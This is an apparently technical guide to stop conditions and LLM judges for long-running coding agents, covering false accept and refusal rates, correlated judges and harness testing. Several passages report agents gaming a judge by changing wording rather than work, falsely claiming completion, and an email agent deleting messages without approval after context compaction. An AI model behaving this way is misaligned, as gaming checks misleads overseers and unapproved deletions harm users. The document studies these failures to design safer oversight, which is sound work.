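Advani's results suggest the opposite. A checklist of five concrete completion criteria left Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC at 0.576 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.573 to 0.517. On AppWorld, the judges saw only the agent's calls to the apps. Adding a hint that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's score from 0.394 to 0.537 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.368 to 0.274. In the phone study, a judge that split each task into necessary sub-goals was less accurate than the plain judge with all five models. It did better than the last-screen judge with three of the models and slightly worse with the other two.

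None of these comparisons isolates the effect of requiring the judge to cite evidence. They also differ in who wrote the criteria. A model wrote the sub-goals in the phone study, while an expert spent three weeks refining the Universal Verifier. Each added criterion also gives the judge another chance to refuse wrongly. If a judge wrongly answers "no" to each of five criteria 5% of the time, independently, it will refuse clean code about 23% of the time.

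### How much authority to give a judge

Some engineers would let a separate judge end the run. The Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the phone study, the best judge matched the settled human label in 90.9% of cases, while two annotators matched each other in 88.4%. Rule-based checks also make mistakes, and those in the browser benchmarks rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. If an engineer would trust a colleague to decide that the work is finished, a judge this accurate seems an adequate substitute.

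But this argument relies on the best judges, measured on the kinds of work their designers built them for. False accept rates in the studies above run from 1% to 45% or more, and they rise for stronger coding agents. Jason Liu's full-trace critic, which wrongly stopped 19.4% of faulty runs, is within that range. Using a judge alone is defensible when a false accept is easy to discover and undo, and the engineer has measured the judge on similar work by the same agent. It is a poor choice for an authentication module that someone may merge in the morning.

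Flynt argues for removing the judge. A judge can't verify that an agent looked in the right places, or used only information it was allowed to see, unless somebody supplies the access rules, timestamps and search records in a form that code can check. Code can then do the checking itself and will give the same result every time. In Flynt's main example, an agent reported that a page did not exist, but the record of tool calls showed that it had never opened the page. Two current models rated the answer 0.85 and 0.9 out of 1, while Flynt's program gave it zero for correctness.

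The two judges in that example saw only the question and the agent's prose, so the comparison shows the value of the record more than the weakness of judges. A judge that also saw the tool calls might have noticed the gap. Flynt's method also needs an adapter for the agent's framework and a person to review each set of rules, and by design it doesn't cover style or quality. Deterministic checks can also be wrong, as the browser benchmarks show. An engineer who allows only such checks would have to drop the condition about unnecessary changes, or hope that a limit on which files may change is close enough.

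A third arrangement lets the judge refuse completion but never grant it alone. The run ends as complete only if the script and the judge both accept, which gives these combined rates:

a = a_script × P(judge accepts | unfinished work that the script accepted)

b = b_script + (1 − b_script) × P(judge refuses | finished work that the script accepted).

Adding even a bad judge can only lower the false accept rate. How much it does so depends on how often the judge and the script make the same errors. Suppose the script wrongly accepts 10% of unfinished states and the judge 20%. If their errors are independent, both accept 2% of unfinished states. If the judge also accepts 80% of the states the script wrongly accepts, that figure is 8%, and the second check has achieved little. A judge that looks for something the tests don't cover, as Spotify's does, is more likely to catch what they miss.

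*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a judge used in this way, to keep bad patches from reaching engineers. On a test set with human verdicts, the judge rejected 83 patches, 72 of them correctly. The other 11 were acceptable, but the developers considered losing them worthwhile to save reviewers' time.

A wrong refusal does more harm inside a loop because it sends correct work back to an agent that has nothing left to fix. If the judge misreads the same code every time, the agent will keep altering finished work until it reaches the hard limit. The engineer can contain this by letting the judge refuse only two or three times for the same reason. The harness then pauses the run and leaves both verdicts for a person to review.

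Based on the numbers, this third arrangement is the best choice for the migration. The tests and the linter decide whether the work can count as complete, and the judge may object to unnecessary changes. In escalation, the judge may call for a person when no rule does, but it may not approve a command that a rule has blocked. Where a task has no deterministic check, such as rewriting a user guide, the judge's acceptance should end the run as "ready for review", not "complete". That label adds no work for the engineer if somebody was already going to read the guide, and it prevents another automated job from publishing the guide before anyone has read it.

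## How errors add up when a check runs after every turn

The false accept rate *a* and the false refusal rate *b* are rates for a single check. Claude Code's /goal evaluator normally runs after every turn, so in a long migration it has many chances to make a false accept before the work is done. A small error rate per check can therefore become a large one over the whole run, and false accepts and false refusals add up in different ways.

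### The risk of stopping early

Suppose the harness checks the migration 20 times while work still remains. The run survives each of these checks with probability 1 − a. If the errors are independent, it survives k checks with probability (1 − a)^k, so

P(early stop) = 1 − (1 − a)^k.

If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting the migration complete (*a* = 5%) and 20 checks run before the work is done (*k* = 20), the probability that the migration finishes is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. The other 64% of migrations are marked complete while work remains. Reducing *a* to 1% lowers that share to 18%.

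| False accept rate per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.25% | 1% | 5% | 12% |

To keep the risk of stopping a run early at 5% over 20 checks, a judge would need a false accept rate of about 0.26%. The Universal Verifier, the best published judge for computer use, wrongly accepted 1–8% of failed runs. At those rates, 20 independent checks would stop between 18% and 81% of runs early. But those rates come from runs that had already ended, and a migration three turns in is usually easier to recognize as unfinished.

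The false accept rate can also change during a run. If aᵢ is the chance of a false accept at check i, given that no earlier check stopped the run, the risk of stopping early within k checks is 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₖ). A judge that errs 1% of the time in the first 15 checks and 17% in the last five, when the code looks nearly done, averages 5% and stops 66% of runs early. About four fifths of those early stops happen in the last five checks, so it matters most to measure the judge's error rate on almost finished work.

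### Expected overrun

Once the work is done, a false refusal adds a turn and the check runs again. An overrun of exactly n turns takes n refusals followed by an acceptance, which has probability bⁿ(1 − b) if the errors are independent. The average is

expected overrun = b / (1 − b) turns.

This is 0.11 turns at b = 10% and one turn at b = 50%. Even the newer browser judges, which refused 35–65% of finished tasks, would add only 0.5 to 1.9 turns on average.

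But extra turns can damage finished work. If each one breaks the code with probability d, the chance that the code breaks before the check accepts it is bd / (1 − b(1 − d)). With d = 20%, that is about 2% at b = 10% and 17% at b = 50%. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a similar condition for checking each step of a task. The checks help only if they lead to more errors being repaired than correct steps being spoiled by false alarms.

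The overrun formula gives far too low an estimate when false refusals are concentrated in certain tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested executable checks written by language models and found that 88–96% of false refusals came from checks that rejected every test case for their task, whether correct or not. Suppose one migration in ten has such a check and the other nine have checks that never refuse finished work. The average *b* is 10%, but the migration with the faulty check always runs to its hard limit. If that limit is 20 turns after the work is finished, the average overrun is 2 turns, whereas the formula gives 0.11.

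### Requiring two checks to agree

An engineer can reduce early stops by ending the run only when two checks both accept. Let each have a = 5% and b = 10%, with independent errors. Both wrongly accept the same unfinished state with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%,

so the risk over 20 checks falls from 64% to 4.9%. Finished work now has to pass both checks, and at least one refuses it with probability

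1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

The expected overrun rises from 0.11 to 0.19 / 0.81 = 0.23 turns, but an extra eighth of a turn is well worth accepting for a thirteenfold reduction in early stops.

A majority vote among three such judges would reduce both kinds of error, to a = 0.7% and b = 2.8%. The early-stop risk would be 13.5%, which is higher than with two judges who must both agree, and the overrun would be only 0.03 turns.

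### When the same error repeats

A judge that misreads a piece of code will probably misread it again next turn if the agent hasn't changed it. In the extreme case, the judge wrongly accepts 5% of migrations at every check and never wrongly accepts the rest. The average *a* is 5%, but 20 checks stop only 5% of runs early, the same as one check would. If the judge instead has a 20% false accept rate in a quarter of migrations and zero in the rest, 20 checks stop 25% of runs early. As long as the rate is constant within each run, differences between runs keep the risk of stopping early below what the formula gives for the average rate.

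For a script, k is better understood as the number of different unfinished states it runs on, because rerunning a deterministic check on unchanged code adds no risk and provides no new evidence.

Shared errors also reduce the value of a second judge. If both judges have false accept rate *a* and their errors on unfinished work have correlation ρ, they both wrongly accept with probability

a² + ρ · a(1 − a).

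The same adjustment applies when they refuse finished work. The table still uses a = 5% and b = 10% for each judge and treats different turns as independent.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Joint a | Early stop over 20 checks | Joint b | Expected overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 4.9% | 19% | 0.23 turns |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 21% | 17% | 0.21 turns |
| 0.56 | 2.9% | 45% | 14% | 0.16 turns |
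| 1 | 5% | 64% | 10% | 0.11 turns |

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Using judges from different providers may not lower the correlation much. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to validate product labels, found a clearer benefit, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open-weight model lowered the correlation to 0.07 in Hossain's data, but the small models were right only about two thirds of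 the time. A majority vote of 11 mixed judges was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

Even unanimous agreement among many judges can be weak evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is roughly

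n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gave 2.2 for the nine. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases.

These studies used preferences, labels and language puzzles, and their correlations mix both kinds of error, so they can't be used as the ρ for a stop decision. The phone-agent study is closer, and its judges shared nearly all their false accepts even though they were built on different model families. An engineer who adds a second language model therefore can't count on the 4.9% from the independent calculation.

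Judging the same answer several times and taking the majority verdict has mixed results. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used eight LLM judges on answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Moving from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised right ones by 7%. A majority vote makes the more common verdict on each answer more likely. It makes accepted answers less reliable only if it raises wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. On the mathematics problems, those factors were 1.05 and 1.03, so the extra calls barely changed how reliable the accepted answers were.

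### Retrying until the check accepts

Failed checks also affect which work finally gets through. Suppose an agent starts afresh after each refusal, and each attempt is right with probability p. In the notation used here, the formula in *Odds Law* (2026) gives the chance that one attempt is accepted as

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

and the chance of an acceptance within T attempts as 1 − (1 − q)^T. More attempts make an acceptance almost certain. But the share of accepted work that is right stays at p(1 − b)/q, however many attempts the agent makes. With p = 10%, a = 5% and b = 10%, a third of accepted attempts are wrong.

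In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues showed that imperfect unit tests limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Iyengar extended this work to tasks of varying difficulty and to correlated checks. In one set of mathematics problems, 10,000 samples from a Llama model included a right answer for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

That calculation assumes the agent doesn't learn from refusals, but Claude Code passes the judge's reason for each refusal to the agent. The reason can lead the agent to missing work. The agent can also learn from it what this judge objects to, and changing the closing summary may satisfy the judge just as well as changing the code. The false accept rate can then rise during the run. If *a* is 2% in the first ten checks and 10% in the next ten, the early-stop risk is 72%, compared with 33% if it stays at 2%.

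*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this happening in production, where one model rewrote another's prompts to score higher with a judge. One rewrite raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred phrasing, without improving the work. In Wahi's later design, the rewriting model keeps a record of earlier objections and has up to three attempts to satisfy them. Wahi acknowledges that a proposal accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at satisfying the judge. The paper is a field report on prompt optimization and does not measure *a* from one attempt to the next.

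Results with tests and error messages are less clear. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), 5.6–18.8% of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones, and feedback sometimes raised the pass rate on visible tests without raising it as much on hidden tests. But in one setting, all 55 programs passed the visible tests without any revision, and five still failed the hidden tests. Weak tests are enough to explain those five failures, because no program had been selected by revising it until it passed.

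*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea that feedback mainly teaches agents to get past a check. Agents wrote programs to compute official figures and could retry if a program failed to run. When error messages guided the retry, 21 of 90 working programs gave wrong figures, compared with 18 of 87 when agents started afresh without being told what had gone wrong. A larger difference would be expected if the agents had mainly learned to get past the check. However, they averaged only about 1.2 attempts, and a crash is harder to argue past than a judge's objection, so the result is weak evidence about 20 rounds with an LLM judge.

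An engineer can limit the problem by using two judges and hiding the second one's reasons from the agent. The first judge explains its refusals so that the agent can keep working. The second runs only when the first accepts, and if the second refuses, the harness returns only "not yet met" or pauses the run.

### Comparing the remedies

The next table applies four remedies to the same invented migration, with 20 turns before completion and a judge with a = 5% and b = 10%. It assumes all errors are independent. The agent wrongly claims completion after 10% of unfinished turns and fails to claim it after 13% of finished ones, rates close to GPT-5.5's on τ²-bench. The script wrongly accepts 10% of unfinished states and refuses 2% of finished ones. The costlier check has a = 2% and b = 5%.

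| Stop rule | Early stop | Expected overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Judge after every turn | 64% | 0.11 turns |
| Judge only when the agent claims completion | 9.5% | 0.28 turns |
| Judge must accept after two turns in a row | 4.4% | 1.35 turns |
| Script first, then judge | 9.5% | 0.13 turns |
| Judge first, then one costlier check | 2.0% | 0.17 turns |

Checking only after a claim of completion reduces k from 20 to about two. But Advani found that false claims are harder to judge than ordinary unfinished work. If the judge accepts half of them, the early-stop risk returns to 64%. Overrun also depends on when the agent claims to be done. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen coding agent whether to submit once its own tests had passed. It chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although 61–72% of the patches it kept working on already passed hidden tests.

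A weak check can still be useful if it runs only once. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier at the end of retail customer-service tasks rejected 61% of wrong outcomes and 17% of right ones. This cut the share of all runs that wrongly passed as complete from 57% to 21%. The same verifier would be nearly useless if it ran after every turn. Its false-accept rate, *a*, is 39%, so five independent checks of unfinished work would produce at least one false accept 92% of the time.

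The harness can also check at fixed intervals. Checking every fifth turn reduces k to four and the early-stop risk to 19%, but finished work waits two turns on average for its first check, and each false refusal adds five more. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the best interval for a related problem, in which a failed check returns the agent to the last verified state. In the paper's tests with GPT-6 Astra, the predicted interval was the cheapest at every price of checking tested.

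Requiring consecutive acceptances helps if something relevant changes between them, such as the code or the tests the agent runs. If a judge misreads the same code twice, its second acceptance adds no information. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this by replaying recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified. One rule stopped the agent after its first passing test run, and another waited for two passes on the same patch. For the Qwen agent in a simple harness, the first rule saved 24–31% of the cost and lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a replication on 386 new runs, waiting for the second pass saved 22.8% and lowered the share solved by 1.0 point, though the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

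The harm from a false accept depends on what the agent would have done next. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent saw its own tests pass, but the loss from stopping was much smaller because the agent would seldom have repaired the patch by continuing. In the simple harness, the agent later changed its patch in 10% of the runs that the two-pass rule would have stopped, and the loss was 0.3 points. In a second harness, SWE-agent, the agent did so in 40% of such runs, and the loss was 2.8 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results.

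Running a deterministic check first reduces the number of unfinished states that reach the judge. If the authentication tests fail after 17 of the 20 turns, the judge can err on only three turns, and the risk of an early stop is 14%. The tests are also cheaper than the judge in many projects. Wahi puts string and count checks first at negligible cost, then a model's review at around ten thousand tokens, then a full evaluation at around ten million. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) likewise tries cheap signals before an expensive quality score, with a fail-safe that ends the loop regardless. Running cheaper checks first saves money, but *a* falls only if every check must accept. If either of two independent checks with *a* = 5% could end the migration alone, the early-stop risk would rise to 87%.

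Confirming with a costlier check is the best remedy in the table, and running that check only when the first judge accepts limits the expense. The first judge wrongly accepts about once in 20 unfinished turns, so the harness needs the costlier check about twice per migration instead of 21 times. An agent that opens the login page and tries to sign in would work better for that check than a second judge reading the transcript.

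### One chance before an irreversible action

The check must catch an escalation condition before the agent acts. If the migration is about to delete rows from the production database and the check fails to call for a person, the rows will be gone before the next check. The chance of missing each such action is *b*. If errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one of m such actions is 1 − (1 − b)^m. At b = 5%, the chance of missing at least one of ten deletions is about 40%.

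When two detectors are combined, either one has to be able to stop the action. Suppose the detectors are independent, and each needlessly stops 5% of harmless actions (a) and misses 10% of the actions that need a person (b). Requiring both to call for a person would raise the miss rate to 19%. Letting either one stop the action lowers it to 1%, but raises needless stops to about 10% of harmless actions. If the detectors are similar models whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, letting either one stop the action lowers the miss rate only to 6%.

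*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which offers design advice but no experiments, recommends human approval before anything irreversible. If a rule always requires that approval, the judge no longer makes the decision, and *b* becomes the share of irreversible commands that the rule misses. The engineer can also have the agent work on a copy of the database, so that a missed deletion damages only the copy and a person can find it before replacing the original.

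## Testing a stop condition before leaving the agent alone

The error rates in those calculations were assumptions. Before leaving the migration to run overnight, the engineer needs to measure the rates with the actual condition, agent and judge, and confirm that the harness acts correctly on each verdict. Much of this testing can use saved states, which take seconds or minutes to check instead of a night. The rest requires running the loop, because some failures appear only when the harness, the model and the tools work together.

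### Listing the states

The engineer starts by listing situations and the correct outcome for each. "Stop" is too broad an outcome, because a run that ends as complete when it should have ended as blocked has gone wrong even though it stopped.

| State of the migration | Correct outcome | How to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Every clause of the condition holds | Stop as complete | Finish a migration, then write a second correct version differently |
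| One authentication test fails | Continue | Undo one change in a finished migration |
| All tests pass, but a billing test has changed | Continue | Loosen one assertion in the billing test |
| The test command reports success, but its log shows that no test ran | Continue | Break the test runner's setup and keep its closing message |
| The new interface lacks a required function | Stop as blocked | Remove the function from a copy of the interface |
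| The next command writes to the production database | Stop for approval before the command runs | Add a step that needs a new database column |
| The agent has used all 20 turns and tests still fail | Stop as out of turns | Start from unfinished work with a lower limit |

Cases where two conditions are met at once need their own rows. If the agent needs approval while tests are still failing, the run should stop for approval. If the agent finishes on turn 20, the last turn allowed, the run should end as complete, not as out of turns.

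Published lists of failures help the engineer find states to test that they hadn't thought of. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of agent failure drawn from 55 studies, including unavailable tools, malformed replies from other services and outdated memory. It includes stopping too early but has no separate entry for continuing to work after the task is done. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists that failure, along with repeating earlier steps for no reason.

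### Saving and labeling snapshots

A snapshot of the migration needs both the files and the conversation, because a script reads the files and Claude Code's /goal evaluator reads only the conversation. The easiest way to collect snapshots is to supervise a few migrations of similar modules and save one after every turn. These snapshots contain mistakes the agent really makes, but they may not include an impossible task or a hidden tool error, so the engineer has to build those cases.

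Bi and colleagues built a dataset of failures this way. They took runs in which the agent had succeeded and injected faults such as a premature stop or a repeated step, so they knew where and how each run went wrong. Starting from successful runs made it less likely that a run also contained an unlabeled mistake. The engineer can do the same by undoing one change in a finished migration.

After that edit, the conversation still shows the old test output, in which everything passed. A judge that accepts the snapshot may be able to recognize failing tests but have missed that the output is out of date. The engineer should therefore rerun the tests and save the new output with the snapshot. The version with the old output is worth keeping as a separate case, since agents sometimes edit code after their last test run.

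The labels must come from something other than the judge under test. If the judge supplies them, its measured error rate will be close to zero because it is being compared with itself. An engineer who constructs a snapshot knows its label from how they made it. To label a recorded snapshot, the engineer can run hidden tests and read the code. Asking a second language model is a poor substitute, partly because models make some of the same errors. In Bi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.1 was the best model at diagnosing failures unaided, with only 18.15% accuracy, though finding the cause of a failure in a long run is harder than deciding whether a migration is finished.

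For a criterion such as "every changed file is needed", two people should label the snapshots separately. If they often disagree, the criterion needs rewriting before anyone tests a judge on it.

### Running the check on known states

Next, the engineer runs the complete check on the snapshots, with the same prompt, model version, input limit and parser that the overnight run will use. The check should pass the finished versions and fail the faulty ones. One trial per snapshot is enough if the check is a script whose tests give stable results.

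An LLM judge needs repeated trials on the same state. If it wrongly accepts that state one time in five, a single trial misses the problem 80% of the time, five trials miss it 33% of the time and ten miss it 11%. Repeated trials also help identify the remedy, because a majority vote won't correct a judge that makes the same mistake all ten times. That judge needs different evidence or a clearer criterion.

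Suppose the judge accepts the snapshot with the altered billing test in all ten trials, because the conversation never mentions that test. The engineer adds the clause requiring a list of all changed files, and the judge now rejects it. The snapshot helped find a fault, but it can no longer provide a fair estimate of the error rate, because the engineer adjusted the condition to fit it. The engineer needs snapshots from other runs for the final measurement.

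### Replaying stop rules on recorded runs

An engineer can also use recorded runs to compare several stop rules without rerunning the agent for each one. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (June 2026), by Sahil Shrivastava, uses this method on a loop in which one agent drafts an answer to a question from supplied passages, a second criticizes the draft, and the first revises it. Shrivastava generated all six rounds once for each question, stored the drafts, and then applied every stop rule to them, so differences between the rules' results could not come from chance variation in the writing.

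The rule of most interest stops when the answer no longer changes in meaning. Software converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, e_t, and computes the distance from the previous draft:

d_t = 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1}).

The loop ends when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. A fuller version also has a judge score every draft and stops when the score no longer rises. Shrivastava chose the thresholds using 20 questions and held out another 60 for the results below.

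| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning stops changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Full version with a judge every round | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen with hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The meaning-based rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of more than 0.02, the largest that Shrivastava counted as equivalent. A simple counter set to three rounds saved more, and stopping at the first draft scored highest among the practical rules, so the experiment gives little reason to detect convergence on such questions. Calling a judge in every round more than doubled token use even though the runs were shorter.

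These results probably don't carry over to a migration. The questions had short answers that often needed only one draft, and a single small model, with 8 billion parameters, acted as writer, critic and judge. But the engineer can use the same method by recording ten supervised migrations, marking the turn at which each was really done, and checking where each candidate rule would have ended it. The recordings have to continue past that turn, up to the hard limit, or the engineer can't detect a false refusal.

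Replaying a stop rule on a recorded run is exact only until the rule would have changed the agent's next action. A replay can find the first point in the recording where a different judge would accept a stop, but it can't predict how the agent would have responded to that judge's different objections before then. The chosen rule therefore still needs to be tested on some fresh runs.

### Estimating the two error rates

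The estimate of *a* is the share of unfinished snapshots that the check accepts, and the estimate of *b* is the share of finished snapshots that it refuses. Suppose the engineer has 120 unfinished and 40 finished snapshots from recorded runs, and the judge wrongly accepts 6 and wrongly refuses 4. The estimates are 5% and 10%. With so few errors, each needs an interval, and the Wilson interval works well for small samples. For an observed rate p̂ in n snapshots, its limits are

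(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 2.3–10.5% for *a* and 4.0–23.1% for *b*. The interval for *a* is wide enough to matter. Over 20 independent checks of unfinished work, the chance of stopping early would be 37% at its lower end and 89% at its upper end.

The true uncertainty is larger because snapshots from one run resemble each other. Kohli's formula for the number of independent votes among judges also applies to the snapshots within a run. Ten snapshots whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent ones, so 120 snapshots from 12 runs count as about 32, and the interval for *a* widens to 1–18%. Recording more runs therefore helps more than saving more turns from the same runs, and rerunning the judge on one snapshot helps even less.

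The estimate also depends on which snapshots are included. Suppose five of the six false accepts came from the 30 snapshots in which the migration was nearly done. The false accept rate is then 17% for those snapshots and 1% for the rest, so the 5% average is inaccurate for both groups. Constructed snapshots distort the average further because the engineer chose them to be difficult. They are useful for finding weaknesses, but an estimate of how often the judge will err overnight should come from ordinary recorded runs.

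If the judge returns a confidence with its verdict, the same snapshots can determine the threshold for acceptance. The figures here are invented:

| Accept at confidence of at least | False accepts (of 120) | False refusals (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14 (12%) | 2 (5%) |
| 0.80 | 6 (5%) | 4 (10%) |
| 0.95 | 2 (2%) | 11 (28%) |

A judge is well calibrated if about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. A poorly calibrated judge can still be useful if it is generally more confident about finished work than unfinished work, because the threshold depends only on how the confidence scores rank. For the migration, where a false accept is worse than a false refusal, 0.95 is the best of the three thresholds. The engineer should then count the errors again on runs not used to choose the threshold.

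Escalation needs separate estimates, from harmless commands and from commands that require approval.

### What a clean result proves

A check may make no mistakes at all in testing. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

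If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 66 | 4.4% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Ten clean trials are thus compatible with a check that fails one time in four. A quick approximation for larger samples is 3/n.

In Jason Liu's second study of Evidence-Carrying Termination, the verifier never stopped too early in 66 runs that started with evidence missing. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.4%. But the runs came from 22 tasks, each run three times. If the three runs of a task always succeed or fail together, there are only 22 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 12.7%. Because no run failed, we can't estimate from these results how correlated the repeated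 runs are. It is therefore safer to use the 12.7% bound, and even that applies only to tasks like Liu's.

The engineer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable invalidates the calculation. A bound of 5% takes 59 trials if no failures are allowed and 93 if one is. If the engineer repairs the check after a failure, they have to restart the count with new snapshots.

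### Looking for loops without a limit

Static analysis, which examines a program's source code without running it, can find some faults. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Agents Do Not Stop* to search for loops that can call a model or a tool repeatedly with nothing to end them.

They count a cap on turns, retries or time as a bound only if it covers the whole repeated path, so a cap on an inner loop doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting it. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count either, because the model may never produce that output. In an NVIDIA sample assistant, for example, if the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

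The tool, IAL-Scan, extracts the loops, model calls, state changes and limits from the code. It connects them in a graph, including links that an agent framework creates implicitly, and looks for unbounded cycles that reach a costly action. It found 340 candidates in 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. GPT-5.5 filtered out those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers then independently read the code for each one and agreed on 94.6% of them. After discussion, they confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that the tool had missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

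These cases were confirmed by reading code, which shows that nothing forces the loops to end, but not that any of them has run forever. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, which is a minimum because Hou and colleagues' tool covers only eight frameworks, and they found seven further cases by checking alerts from two other methods. They don't report how many loops the projects contain, so the share of loops without a bound is unknown.

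The filtering step also shows why relying on a single verdict is risky. The code analysis returned the same 340 candidates on every run, but GPT-5.5 kept 68 of the real faults on the first run, 64 on the second and 60 on the third.

*λ_A* (2026) describes a simpler tool that checks configuration files. It warns, for example, when a group chat between agents has neither a maximum number of turns nor an agreed closing message. The tool accepts a closing message as a way to end the run, but the model may never write it, so Hou and colleagues' stricter definition is better for unattended runs.

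In the migration, the most likely fault of this kind is in the engineer's own overnight script. Suppose it restarts Claude Code whenever the connection drops. Each session is limited to six hours, but the script can restart it any number of times, so the total running time has no limit. The engineer can find this fault by following every path that leads back to a model call and asking which line of code would end it. A coding agent can help with the search. Hou and colleagues had Codex look for unbounded loops in the 264 projects that contained the candidates, and its 140 alerts included 50 of the 68.

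### Running the whole loop with simulated tools

Even when a check returns the right verdict, the harness can handle it incorrectly. To test the harness cheaply, the engineer replaces the model and the judge with short scripts that return fixed replies, and lowers the hard limit to five turns.

| Fixed replies | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The judge always answers "not yet met" | The run ends after turn 5 as out of turns |
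| The judge always answers "met", but the tests fail | The run continues |
| The judge returns unreadable text | The harness records "no verdict" and does not accept the work |
| The agent asks for approval and waits | The run stops for approval, and no database command runs |
| The agent keeps talking without using a tool | The guard against idle turns returns control |

Each of these trials takes seconds and gives the same result every time, so the engineer can repeat them after every change to the harness. In each trial, the engineer should compare the status the harness records with the expected one and count the model calls. A run that ends after five turns but makes a sixth model call has a faulty counter.

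The real agent then takes over from the script, on a task small enough to finish in about three turns, so that the trial reaches the completion check before the limit. The test runner can be real, but the production database has to be a simulation that records every command and returns plausible results, with occasional errors and delays. The trial passes if the record contains no write before approval, regardless of what the agent reports.

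Simulated tools make it safe to let the agent fail. The engineer can remove a function the agent needs from the interface, leave a database password in a configuration file, or have the database return "success" above an error message. But an agent may behave differently with real tools, and a simulation contains only the errors its author thought of. A final trial on a disposable copy of the real system catches some of what the simulation leaves out.

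### The inbox that was too large

Five-turn trials are too short to test whether the agent will still stop after compaction. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, which may omit the instruction to stop.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without her approval. Tom's Hardware reports that she twice told it to stop but could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer to kill its processes.

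Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the workflow had performed well for weeks in a test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and compaction dropped her instruction. The accounts all rely on her posts, and they differ on the damage. Windows Central describes hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Yue was also unsure whether she had removed every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, so her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

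*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and a compaction prompt chosen to match the incident. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails and an instruction not to act until told. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, it received a scripted message to go on, such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it did so after compaction in 30 of them.

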